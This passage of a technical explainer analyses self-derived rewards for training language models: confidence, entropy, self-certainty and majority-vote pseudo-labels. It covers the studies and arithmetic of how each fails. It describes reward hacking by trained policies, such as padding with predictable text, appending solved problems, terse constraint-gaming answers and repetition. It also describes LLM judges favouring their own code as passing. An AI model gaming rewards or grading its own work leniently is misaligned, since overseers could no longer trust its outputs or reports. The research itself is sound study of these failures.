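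A model can also write one answer but score another as more likely. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) exposed three models to repeated false statements, then tested both what they wrote and how they scored given answers. In ten of the 17 false assertions a Llama model made about a city, it gave the true answer a higher average token probability than the false one. The same happened in five cases for a Gemma model and one for a Qwen model. "The model's probability of being right" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies which text to score and how.

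### Common strings and rare ones

Even when a task has one correct answer and one way to write it, the answer's probability can affect whether a model gets it right. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on mechanical tasks where the output's likelihood should not matter. When asked to reverse a list of words, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was unlikely. On a simple letter-shifting cipher, its accuracy was 51% for likely messages and 13% for unlikely ones. GPT-4 also counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29, and the number 29 is much rarer than 30 in ordinary text.

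Suppose, for example, that the model's processing of the letters favours 29 over 30 by three to two, but 30 is three times as common in text. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of two to one for 30. Relying on frequency like this makes sense when the task is to predict text and the evidence is unclear. But it also produces the same wrong answer, 30, in most rollouts, so sampling more rollouts doesn't remove the error.

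Reasoning before answering reduces the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy et al., 2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. The model did much better overall, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens to reach unlikely answers. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a system which compares several lines of reasoning may favour those with likelier conclusions because they seem more plausible. This is a conjecture, since o1's internal workings are not public, but a self-derived reward would make the same selection during training.

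### Judges that favour familiar text

The usual measure of how predictable a model finds a text is its perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$. If every token has probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2. A reward equal to the average log-probability, such as the one He and colleagues used in their single-problem experiments, is minus the logarithm of perplexity, so by definition it is higher for more predictable text. A model that reads two responses and gives a verdict could in principle judge them on something other than predictability, and several experiments test whether it does.

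*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found early signs that models favour their own answers, with GPT-4 giving its own a 10% higher win rate and Claude-v1 a 25% higher one. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one.

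Wataoka and colleagues attribute this bias to familiarity. Four of the six open models they examined favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. Most of the six treated their own text and other models' text about the same when perplexity was equal. The researchers did not test the explanation on GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, because they could not obtain its perplexities.

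Newer tests support a weaker version of the claim. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), Awuni, Achenie and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from four model families and found that judges gave their own family 3 to 8 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. Text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated effect of family by 61%, though they do not treat the reduction as proof of causation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which paired answers in different languages, perplexity correlated only weakly with preference (−0.3 to −0.4), explaining at most 16% of the variance.

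A model's recognition of its own work may be one of them. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code would pass certain tests, then compared their answers with the actual results. When the code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly predicted a pass 38% of the time for its own code and 2% of the time for code from unrelated models. Some of the difference could arise because stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot. But on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparably strong model had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly predict a pass for its own code as for the other model's. Among the open models, the bias persisted even for the lowest-perplexity code. It appeared when a judge recognised its own code and reversed when it did not.

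Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested for self-preference with writing style held constant. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same 200 pre-written sentences, then scored all the sets without being told which model had chosen them. Self-preference disappeared after the analysis controlled for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that barely discriminated, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. This would be expected if familiar wording drives the bias, but it also fits Chae and colleagues' interpretation that studies often mistake differences in quality for self-preference.

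Familiarity is therefore one of several influences on a model's judgment of a text, so it can affect rewards based on an evaluator model's opinion, such as Rentschler and Roberts's. A reward based on average log-probability, however, measures only familiarity.

### Where probability does track correctness

A model's probabilities can still carry information about correctness. A model is *calibrated* if a fraction $t$ of the answers to which it gives probability $t$ are correct. For example, 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% should be correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) reproduces OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D closely matched its accuracy, but reinforcement learning made the match worse.

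Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining has this effect. Let $A$ be the set of responses whose probability exceeds some threshold. Multiply the probability of everything in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the total is 1. At $s=1$, the loss changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal L}{ds}\right|_{s=1}=\hat p(A)-p(A)$$

If the model gives $A$ a total of 70% but $A$ makes up only 60% of the training text, a smaller $s$ lowers the loss. Training keeps adjusting the model until the two figures agree, provided the model is flexible enough. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, so nothing in it keeps them equal.

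The derivation relates the model's probabilities to the text, and relates them to the truth only if the text contains no errors, as Kalai and colleagues assume. In the myth example, a model that gives the myth 70% matches its training text perfectly but is wrong about the world. Multiple-choice exams are close to the best case for calibration because the answer is a single letter, with no competing wordings. A certainty reward over several hundred tokens of working measures something quite different, so GPT-4's result doesn't show that such a reward would be calibrated.

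Clean text would not remove errors either. Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from random false ones. They use the model itself as the classifier, counting a statement as true if its probability exceeds a threshold. With $V$ the set of valid statements, $E$ the set of errors, and $\delta$ the size of the calibration gap $\hat p(A)-p(A)$ at that threshold,

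$$\text{error rate}\;\ge\;2\times\text{misclassification rate}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of statements, and possible errors far outnumber valid statements, then about 20% or more of what it generates is wrong. Facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

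Errors like these usually come with low confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. A model with no information about the date would give each one a probability of about 0.3%, which is low enough to show that its answer is unreliable. But an agreement reward favors the most common answer, however small its share. If 64 rollouts choose among 365 dates at random, the chance that at least two match is 99.7%. The vote can then make a date that matched by chance the pseudo-label, and training raises that date's probability.

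Admitting ignorance would be better, but common grading schemes discourage it. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. They propose announcing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 90%. A majority vote is also all-or-nothing, so "I don't know" gets no credit unless it is the most common answer.

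### Confident errors in a calibrated model

Take 1,000 questions with two possible answers each, and a model whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated:

| Probability of the leading answer | Questions | Leading answer right | Leading answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 80 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

At first, a sampled answer is correct 73.8% of the time. Complete sharpening makes the model always give its leading answer, which raises accuracy to 82%. So calibration explains why a self-derived reward can improve accuracy. But on the 180 questions where the leading answer is wrong, accuracy falls from 27% to zero. The model initially had 95% confidence in 20 of those wrong answers, and after sharpening it has nearly 100% confidence in all 180.

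Calibration is an average over questions, so it can hide a group on which the model is badly wrong. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to each of its answers on 1,000 questions. It is right on 893 of 950 ordinary questions, but on only 7 of 50 questions about popular myths. With 900 correct answers in total, it looks perfectly calibrated, although it is right on only 14% of the myth questions. A reward based on its confidence would strengthen its wrong answers to the other 43 myth questions.

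Calibration is mainly useful for judging which questions the model has answered more reliably. Group-relative training discards that information because it compares only rollouts for the same question. It also reinforces each majority rollout more strongly when agreement is lower. Under the GRPO formula, if a share $p$ of the rollouts give the majority answer, each of them gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 0.23 when 95% agree and 0.82 when 60% agree. In the table, the leading answers at 60% are wrong eight times as often as those at 95%, yet each rollout that gives one receives more than three times the reinforcement.

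## Confidence rewards and the short, repetitive or stock answers they favour

A certainty reward scores every token of a rollout, and most of those tokens are connecting prose or routine algebra. A policy can therefore increase its reward by changing how it writes, even if it solves no more problems. Multiplying token probabilities favours short responses, while averaging them favours padded ones. Still, these rewards have raised accuracy in short training runs, sometimes by a lot.

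### The probability of the whole response

One option is to use the probability of the complete response, the product of its token probabilities, as the reward: $r_{\text{prob}}(x,y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, arrived at this formula by asking what training on majority votes does. Their answer was that it makes independent samples more likely to match. The probability that two samples match is

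$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^2=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

which is the average of $r_{\text{prob}}$. Their method, RLSC, maximises this quantity directly, so it needs neither a vote nor a program that extracts answers.

This reward isn't equivalent to voting, because two samples match only if every token is the same. An answer's probability is therefore split among different wordings of the working as well as of the answer itself. If a correct answer has a probability of 60%, divided equally among 1,000 write-ups, each write-up receives a reward of 0.0006, while a wrong answer with a single stock write-up at 5% receives 0.05.

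Li and colleagues report large gains from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B for only 10 or 20 steps, with 16 samples per question, on problems from AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 10.7% to 32.4% on Minerva, both mathematics tests. On the AIME problems used for training, it rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, or from four of 30 problems to eight. A smaller model gained 27 points on MATH500 but lost three on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. Li and colleagues also note that the original model often failed to function properly in their evaluation, so some of the improvement may have come from learning to respond in a usable form.

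The formula favours short responses because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with length. A response of ten tokens at 0.9 each gets a reward of 0.35, while one of a hundred tokens gets 0.00003, although the model was equally sure of each token. To match the short response, the long one would need about 0.99 per token. The extreme case is an empty response. If the model gives a probability of 0.01 to stopping immediately, the empty response gets a higher reward than any 100-token response whose token probabilities have a geometric mean below 0.955.

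Machine translation researchers had already met this problem. Stahlberg and Byrne reported in 2019 that their model gave the empty translation the highest probability for more than half of their test sentences. Ordinary decoding had hidden this defect because it didn't search enough to find the empty translation. Reinforcement learning on $r_{\text{prob}}$ also searches for probable text, and it can run for much longer.

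Li and colleagues noticed that their trained models wrote shorter answers, but did not measure the change in length. They present it as a benefit, saying the models had learned to find the answer early and avoid redundant reasoning. Shorter answers can be an improvement, but the reward would favour them whether or not the omitted reasoning was redundant.

RLSC also has a variant that adds a constant $\alpha$ to each sample's weight, giving the loss

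$$-\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)+\alpha\big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is a frozen copy of the current policy. Li and colleagues found that even a small value such as 0.1 helped. But a response of 300 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of 0.0000002, so its weight is almost exactly 0.1, as is that of nearly every other long response. A ten-token response at 0.95 has a weight of 0.70. Only very short responses stand out. Equal weights push the policy in no particular direction on average, because $\sum_y\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\sum_y\pi=0$. If the reported runs used this variant, confidence can explain little of their gains on long solutions.

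### Averages over tokens

An obvious fix for the length problem is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. EM-RL, a method from Agarwal and colleagues (2025), includes this mean log-probability, $\frac1T\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, as a reward, and He and colleagues also used it in their single-problem experiments.

A second version of EM-RL uses negative mean token entropy as its reward, as does Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the motivation for EM-RL is that instruction-tuned models may already have reasoning abilities that can be brought out by concentrating probability on their most confident outputs.

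The entropy and log-probability rewards are closely related. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at some position. The entropy is 0.325, so the entropy reward there is −0.325 whichever token the policy samples. The log-probability reward is −0.105 for the likely token and −2.303 for the unlikely one, which also averages −0.325 over the policy's samples. The log-probability reward therefore penalises an unlikely choice directly, while the entropy reward penalises it only if the text that follows becomes less predictable.

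Prabhudesai and colleagues tested RENT on six models and five benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500, and on problems from the AMC and AIME competitions it rose from 42.3% to 51.8% and from 11.0% to 27.0%, respectively. The researchers also trained the same models on a reward for format alone, to check that RENT was not just teaching them to put answers in the expected format. RENT did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons.

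The controls still account for part of the improvement. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score over the five benchmarks from 50.2% to 57.7%. The format reward and a random reward of 0 or 1 each raised it to 52.8%, so about a third of the gain required no information about confidence. The rest is good evidence that low entropy helped on these problems, at least for the length of these runs.

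Now add padding. Ten tokens at 0.9 have a mean log-probability of −0.105. If the policy adds 90 tokens at 0.99, the mean rises to

$$\frac{10\times(-0.105)+90\times(-0.010)}{100}\approx-0.020$$

The original ten tokens and the answer have not changed. If the model has only two options at each step, the entropy reward also rises, from −0.325 to −0.083. The sequence probability falls from 0.35 to 0.14. Averaging therefore removes the incentive to be brief and rewards diluting the uncertain parts of a solution with text that the model can predict easily. Repeating earlier text is one of the simplest ways to do that.

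Prabhudesai and colleagues also measured how strongly entropy correlates with accuracy in different parts of a response. The correlation was strongest near the end and weak near the beginning. A reward based only on the last part would use the most informative tokens, but it would be even easier to exploit by padding, since extra text at the end could replace all the text being scored.

Scoring only the final answer would avoid the dilution. RLSF, one such method that He and colleagues list, rewards the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in the answer. But Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the entropy of the answer tokens alone correlated only weakly with accuracy. This is probably because the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes it, so the model is confident in those tokens whether or not the reasoning is correct.

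### Self-certainty

The remaining certainty reward compares the model's distribution with a uniform one. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call it self-certainty and use it as the only reward in their method, Intuitor:

$$r_{\text{sc}}(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{T\,|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w\in\mathcal V}\log\big(|\mathcal V|\,p_t(w)\big)$$

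Here $U$ is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary $\mathcal V$. The reward is zero when the model's distribution is also uniform and grows as that distribution becomes more uneven.

Because the inner sum gives every token equal weight, self-certainty can rank distributions differently from entropy. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a model that gives them probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. A model that gives them 0.70, 0.299, 0.0005 and 0.0005 is much less sure of the next token, with an entropy of 0.62, but its self-certainty is higher, at 2.81, because two of its probabilities are so close to zero.

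Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any given position. Halving the probability of every implausible token would raise the self-certainty score by almost 0.69 but barely change the text. Zhao and colleagues report that using self-certainty as a loss, which adjusts these probabilities directly, led to reward hacking and collapse. Intuitor instead samples rollouts and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

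Intuitor's early results were strong. Zhao and colleagues used it to train Qwen2.5-3B on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2% on MATH500 and from 67.3% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With training on the answer key, accuracy reached 63.6% and 82.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accuracy rose from 9.3% to 15.3% with Intuitor but was 8.5% after training on the answer key.

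After ten updates, Intuitor scored 61.8% and 81.1% on the two mathematics tests, ahead of training on the answer key on both. Its final scores were slightly lower, though the drop is small enough to be noise. Scores from training on the answer key kept improving.

Training on self-certainty raised the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, the model produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt, and afterwards it stopped. A certainty reward therefore does not always lead to repetition. This model's original output was so poor that coherent text also scored higher on self-certainty.

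Self-certainty is still an average over tokens, so padding can raise it. In the two-option case, ten tokens with probability 0.9 have a self-certainty of 0.51, and adding 90 tokens with probability 0.99 raises it to 1.50. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier findings that self-certainty is less biased towards long text than entropy or perplexity. That may be true of text generated without a reward for self-certainty.

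### Five rewards on the same model

He et al. compared the four certainty rewards and majority voting on one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and one set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, tuning the training settings separately for each reward. The failures closely matched those expected from the arithmetic.

When the reward was sequence probability, responses became too short and the model became more confident. When it was mean log-probability or token entropy, the model filled its responses with repeated text, and entropy fell without a matching gain in correctness. Self-certainty and majority voting declined gradually, but they kept a higher label accuracy than the other rewards and did not collapse within one pass through the problems, roughly 270 updates.

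He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probability over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. In their own comparison, though, that reward was one of the two that produced repetition.

Changing the number of rollouts or the size of each update had little effect on the results for self-certainty, but He and colleagues note that it also improved the model less. A reward that changes a policy only slightly will take longer to damage it, so self-certainty may be less robust than these results suggest. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 delayed collapse for the other three certainty rewards, but with self-certainty it kept entropy high throughout and lowered accuracy.

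Zhao and colleagues agree with part of this ranking. In their tests, training on entropy or on random rewards ended in what they call catastrophic collapse, while self-certainty gave stable improvements. Prabhudesai and colleagues found the reverse order for final accuracy, with RENT averaging 57.7% on the five benchmarks and Intuitor 55.5%. Training scale may matter here, because Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on fewer than 510 problems for every benchmark except GSM8K, and on only 30 for AIME, where RENT had its biggest lead.

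### A likelihood bonus from a frozen model

Except for Li and colleagues' frozen copy, the scorer in all the experiments above is the policy itself, which changes during training. Freezing the scorer might seem safer. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) provide a test of this idea in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, although their aim was different.

Their prompts combine a request with constraints that a program can check, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Training on those checks alone teaches a policy to satisfy the constraints and neglect the request. One trained policy, asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, replied "config", which passed the check.

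Yoon and colleagues reasoned that a good response should also be likely given the request without its constraints. So they added a bonus for likelihood:

$$r=r_{\text{ver}}+0.1\,e^{\ell}\quad\text{if } r_{\text{ver}}>0$$

Here $r_{\text{ver}}$ is the share of constraints that the response satisfies. The exponent $\ell$ is the response's mean log-probability under the fixed starting policy, given the request alone. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol graded quality from 1 to 10.

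| Policy | Constraints satisfied | Quality | Mean log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checks only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checks plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |

As designed, the bonus raised likelihood well above its starting level, but the responses became long and repetitive. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. Quality ended up slightly lower than without the bonus.

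The bonus does not explain the whole fall from 3.98 to 1.91, since quality also fell to 2.16 without it. The experiment shows that rewarding likelihood did not prevent the drop in quality and changed the bad responses from too terse to too repetitive.

The bonus is small compared with the checks, which contribute up to 1 to the reward. A mean log-probability of −1.50 adds about 0.02, and one of −0.68 adds about 0.05. But when all the rollouts in a group satisfy the same share of their constraints, only the bonus distinguishes them, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies that 0.03 difference into a full-sized advantage.

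When a policy scores itself, its score can rise because it now assigns higher probability to the same text. Freezing the scorer rules this out. Here the scorer gave any particular text the same score throughout, so the increase must have come from different text. The policy can still raise its score by producing text that the frozen model can easily predict.

### Frozen and online self-certainty

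Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with either the unchanged base model or the current policy (the "online scorer"). With the base model as scorer, the policy learned near update 100 to exploit the reward by appending a second, already solved problem to its answer. Response length jumped and validation accuracy collapsed. Training with the online scorer stayed stable.

The appended problem is padding like that in the arithmetic above, since its text is easy to predict and raises the average. In principle, it should raise an online score too. The difference may arise because a frozen score can rise only if the text changes, whereas an online score also rises as the policy becomes more certain of what it already writes. Once the policy is nearly certain of most tokens, easy extra text adds little to the average. This conjecture would explain a weaker incentive to pad, but it doesn't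 imply protection from wrong answers.

Zhao and colleagues go further and conclude that the online score prevents reward exploitation. As evidence, they report that correct responses on MATH500 had higher self-certainty than incorrect ones, with the clearest separation in the policy trained with Intuitor. This shows that the reward was still informative when they measured it.

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty does not stay informative. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, they ran Intuitor with an online scorer on three models, and accuracy rose and then declined on all three. Between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In natural logarithms, this increase means the geometric mean of the token probabilities across the vocabulary fell by a factor of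 about 670. Accuracy also reached zero with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

Accuracy also rose early in these runs. When Lu and colleagues used an answer key to pick the best checkpoint, Intuitor had raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on 12 benchmarks from 39.2% to 43.5%, almost as high as training on the correct answers (43.8%). The Llama model's best checkpoint was only 0.2 points better than its starting point.

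In one of their examples, a problem about the divisors of 284, the final policy repeatedly listed and verified the divisors but left out 142, although it had computed 284 ÷ 2 = 142 earlier in the same response. Its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the best checkpoint. Across responses, the share taken by the most frequent word rose from 9.1% to 11.5%, a mild form of repetition.

Lu and colleagues also tested which tokens caused the decline. They ranked the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained separate policies, each rewarded for the average self-certainty within one band of the ranking. Rewarding the most certain tenth gave fast early gains but a steep later decline. Rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain, with accuracy ending at about 60%. This fits the padding account, because easy text falls in the top band, while the bottom band still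 contains the steps the model is unsure about.

The step counts do not support a simple rule that Intuitor is stable in short runs and collapses in long ones. Lu and colleagues saw complete collapse by step 80, whereas He and colleagues saw only a gradual decline over about 270 updates. The studies used different models and problem sets, and a step can cover very different numbers of rollouts. An online scorer does not guarantee stability, and the evidence that it is safer than a frozen one comes mainly from a single comparison by Zhao and colleagues.

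### Does the loss of uncertainty damage reasoning?

Padding and brevity can raise the reward without improving the answers. They do not fully explain why accuracy falls, since a policy could in principle keep its correct solution and add the padding afterwards. According to He and colleagues' summary, *No Free Lunch* (Zhang et al., 2025) attributes the early gains to learning the correct output format, and the later decline to suppressing transitional words that support reasoning and tend to occur where entropy is high.

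The mechanism is plausible because a word such as "however" or "alternatively" often stands at a point where the solution could go several ways. If the model gives continuing and changing course equal probability, any reward for certainty penalizes it. A policy that always continues avoids the penalty but loses the chance to correct a mistake. The part about format also agrees with the controls of Prabhudesai and colleagues and with the recovery of Zhao and colleagues' smallest model.

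He and colleagues object that this account cannot predict when sharpening will help or hurt. They used majority voting as the reward to train two base models and two supervised fine-tuned models. The base models started with higher entropy but had lower reward accuracy and collapsed sooner. He and colleagues argue that the base models should have done better if high entropy supported reasoning. They conclude that falling entropy is a consequence of sharpening and does not determine its outcome.

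Their comparison shows that a model's overall entropy is a poor predictor of how training will go. It is weaker evidence against the claim about transitional words, because that claim concerns changes within one model. A base model may have high entropy because it is uncertain about format, wording or even whether to answer the question, and none of that uncertainty helps it reason. Removing it could improve accuracy at first, as Zhang and colleagues propose, while removing the uncertainty at a turning point in a solution could reduce accuracy later. The divisor example also complicates their account, because that policy kept checking its work to the end but the checks no longer corrected anything.

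## Majority answers used as labels

An agreement reward depends only on final answers, so a policy can raise it only by giving the same answer more often, not by adding padding or stock phrases. More agreement improves accuracy if the shared answer is right. Training on majority votes has often raised accuracy sharply.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the policy trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without the answers. The reward is the majority vote described earlier, repeated with the new policy after each GRPO update, so the pseudo-labels can change during training. The tests are small, and training makes 80 passes over the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and 10 over MATH500.

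Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a single sampled answer rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, from 35.6% to 68.1% on AMC, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. On GPQA, the science test, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Across the six main models, the gain on AIME ranged from 5 to 27 points, while the change on GPQA ranged from −1.4 to +4.9 points.

Zuo and colleagues' models became more accurate than their initial majority answers, which they could not have done by only learning to repeat those answers. After training on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy was more than 20 points above that of its initial 16-sample majority. On MATH500, the 7B model's learning curve came close to that of a run trained on the test's true answers.

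Some of the improvement probably comes from learning to finish within the token limit, which has little to do with mathematics. Zuo and colleagues trained the 1.5B model separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH500. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 32.5% of those at level four, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, under a limit of 3,072. Training cut that average to 624 tokens and raised accuracy to 71.2%. A response cut off at the limit never states an answer, and rewarding the majority answer among the finished rollouts can train the model to stop sooner. On the hardest level, where stopping sooner mattered less, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 39.2%.

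### Right rewards from wrong labels

TTRL raised accuracy on AIME even though most of its initial pseudo-labels were wrong. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, label accuracy started at 37%, or about 11 of the 30 problems, but reward accuracy started at 92%. The difference comes from the "Lucky Hits" described earlier, where a wrong answer correctly earns 0 because it doesn't match the wrong pseudo-label. The model's wrong answers were scattered, and the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

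The two percentages are consistent. A correct pseudo-label gives every rollout the right reward, so all the reward errors came from the 63% of problems with a wrong pseudo-label. About 13% of the rewards on those problems must have been wrong (0.08 ÷ 0.63).

A reward accuracy of 92% is less impressive than it sounds because the model answered correctly only about 13% of the time. Giving every rollout a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate and taught the model nothing. The few wrong rewards also have the most influence on training. If a wrong majority answer accounts for 10% of the rollouts, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +3 and every other rollout −0.33, including the correct ones.

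Scattering also requires many possible wrong answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but GPQA questions have only four options. If a model spreads its rollouts almost evenly over the four and a wrong option wins narrowly, about half the rollouts receive the wrong reward, because they give either that option or the correct one. This may be one reason for the small gains on GPQA, along with the specialised knowledge it tests.

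### When the wrong answers agree

The general rule appears in Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*. Let $p_m$ be the share of rollouts that give the majority answer and $p_t$ the share that give the true answer. The share of rollouts with a wrong reward is then

$$\text{reward error}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the majority answer is correct}\\ p_m+p_t & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

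In the second case, majority rollouts earn 1 instead of 0, and correct rollouts earn 0 instead of 1. On AIME, both groups were a small share of the rollouts at first, so few rewards were wrong. Sharpening increases $p_m$, so this protection weakens as training continues. In the earlier example, where the policy starts with a wrong answer at 40% and the correct one at 30%, the reward error rises from 70% to 98% in four full updates.

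Tan and colleagues compare the vote with a softer reward equal to the share of rollouts that give the same answer. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, three are correct, and one gives a different wrong answer. The table shows the rewards, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Final answer | Rollouts | True reward | Majority vote | Frequency reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common, wrong | 4 | 0 (−0.77) | 1 (+1) | 0.5 (+0.77) |
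| Correct | 3 | 1 (+1.29) | 0 (−1) | 0.375 (−0.26) |
| Other, wrong | 1 | 0 (−0.77) | 0 (−1) | 0.125 (−2.32) |
| *Average error* | | *0* | *0.875* | *0.5* |

Majority voting gets seven of the eight rewards wrong, a mean error of 0.875. With frequency rewards, the four majority rollouts are each off by 0.5, the three correct ones by 0.625, and the last by 0.125. These errors add up to 4, so the mean error is 0.5.

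Despite their lower average error, frequency rewards still strengthen the wrong majority answer and weaken the correct one, though less severely in this example. If the correct answer had one rollout and the other wrong answer three, the frequency reward would again have the lower average error (0.5 against 0.625), but the correct rollout's advantage would be −2.32 instead of the −1 it gets under majority voting. Tan and colleagues prove that frequency rewards bring the advantages closer to the true ones whenever the correct answer is the second most common, but this guarantee doesn't hold when another wrong answer is also more common than the correct one.

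Frequency rewards also introduce errors on problems where the majority vote would have been right. Tan and colleagues' main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems. Average accuracy over six tests rose from 25.7% to 27.1% with frequency rewards, 33.0% with majority votes, and 38.9% with true answers.

### Over-reward and under-reward

Tan and colleagues define three measures of what goes wrong. Let $r_i$ be the reward that training uses for rollout $i$ of $G$, $r_i^*$ the true reward, and $v_i$ the reward the rollout would receive if the votes came from the policy that generated it.

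$$\text{noise}=\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \text{coupling}=1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-v_i|,\qquad \text{skew}=\frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}}-\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

*Noise* is the average error in the table. *Coupling* measures how closely the reward follows the policy's own assessment. It is always 1 in TTRL, where $r_i$ and $v_i$ are the same. It can be lower only if something besides the policy contributes to the reward, such as the other models in RLER, Tan and colleagues' ensemble method.

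*Skew* is FN/FP minus $p_t/(1-p_t)$, where FN is the average amount by which rewards are too low and FP is the average amount by which they are too high. Random errors that affect all rollouts equally would make FN/FP equal $p_t/(1-p_t)$, so a negative skew means more over-reward than random errors would cause. Skew can mislead on a single problem. For the eight rollouts under the majority vote, it is 0.75 − 0.6 = +0.15, which indicates under-reward although four of the seven errors are over-rewards. Pooling them with a second problem whose eight rollouts are all correct changes the skew to −1.45. When the majority is right, FN and FP are both zero, so FN/FP is undefined.

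Tan and colleagues generated 375,000 arithmetic expressions of varying difficulty, using addition, subtraction, whole-number division and remainders. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on deliberately corrupted rewards to separate the three effects. More noise slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. For a fixed amount of noise, the policy did better when most errors were under-rewards. Stronger coupling helped on problems where the majority answer was correct and hurt on the rest.

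A second experiment used ordinary majority voting but corrected some of its errors with the true answers:

| Rewards corrected during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

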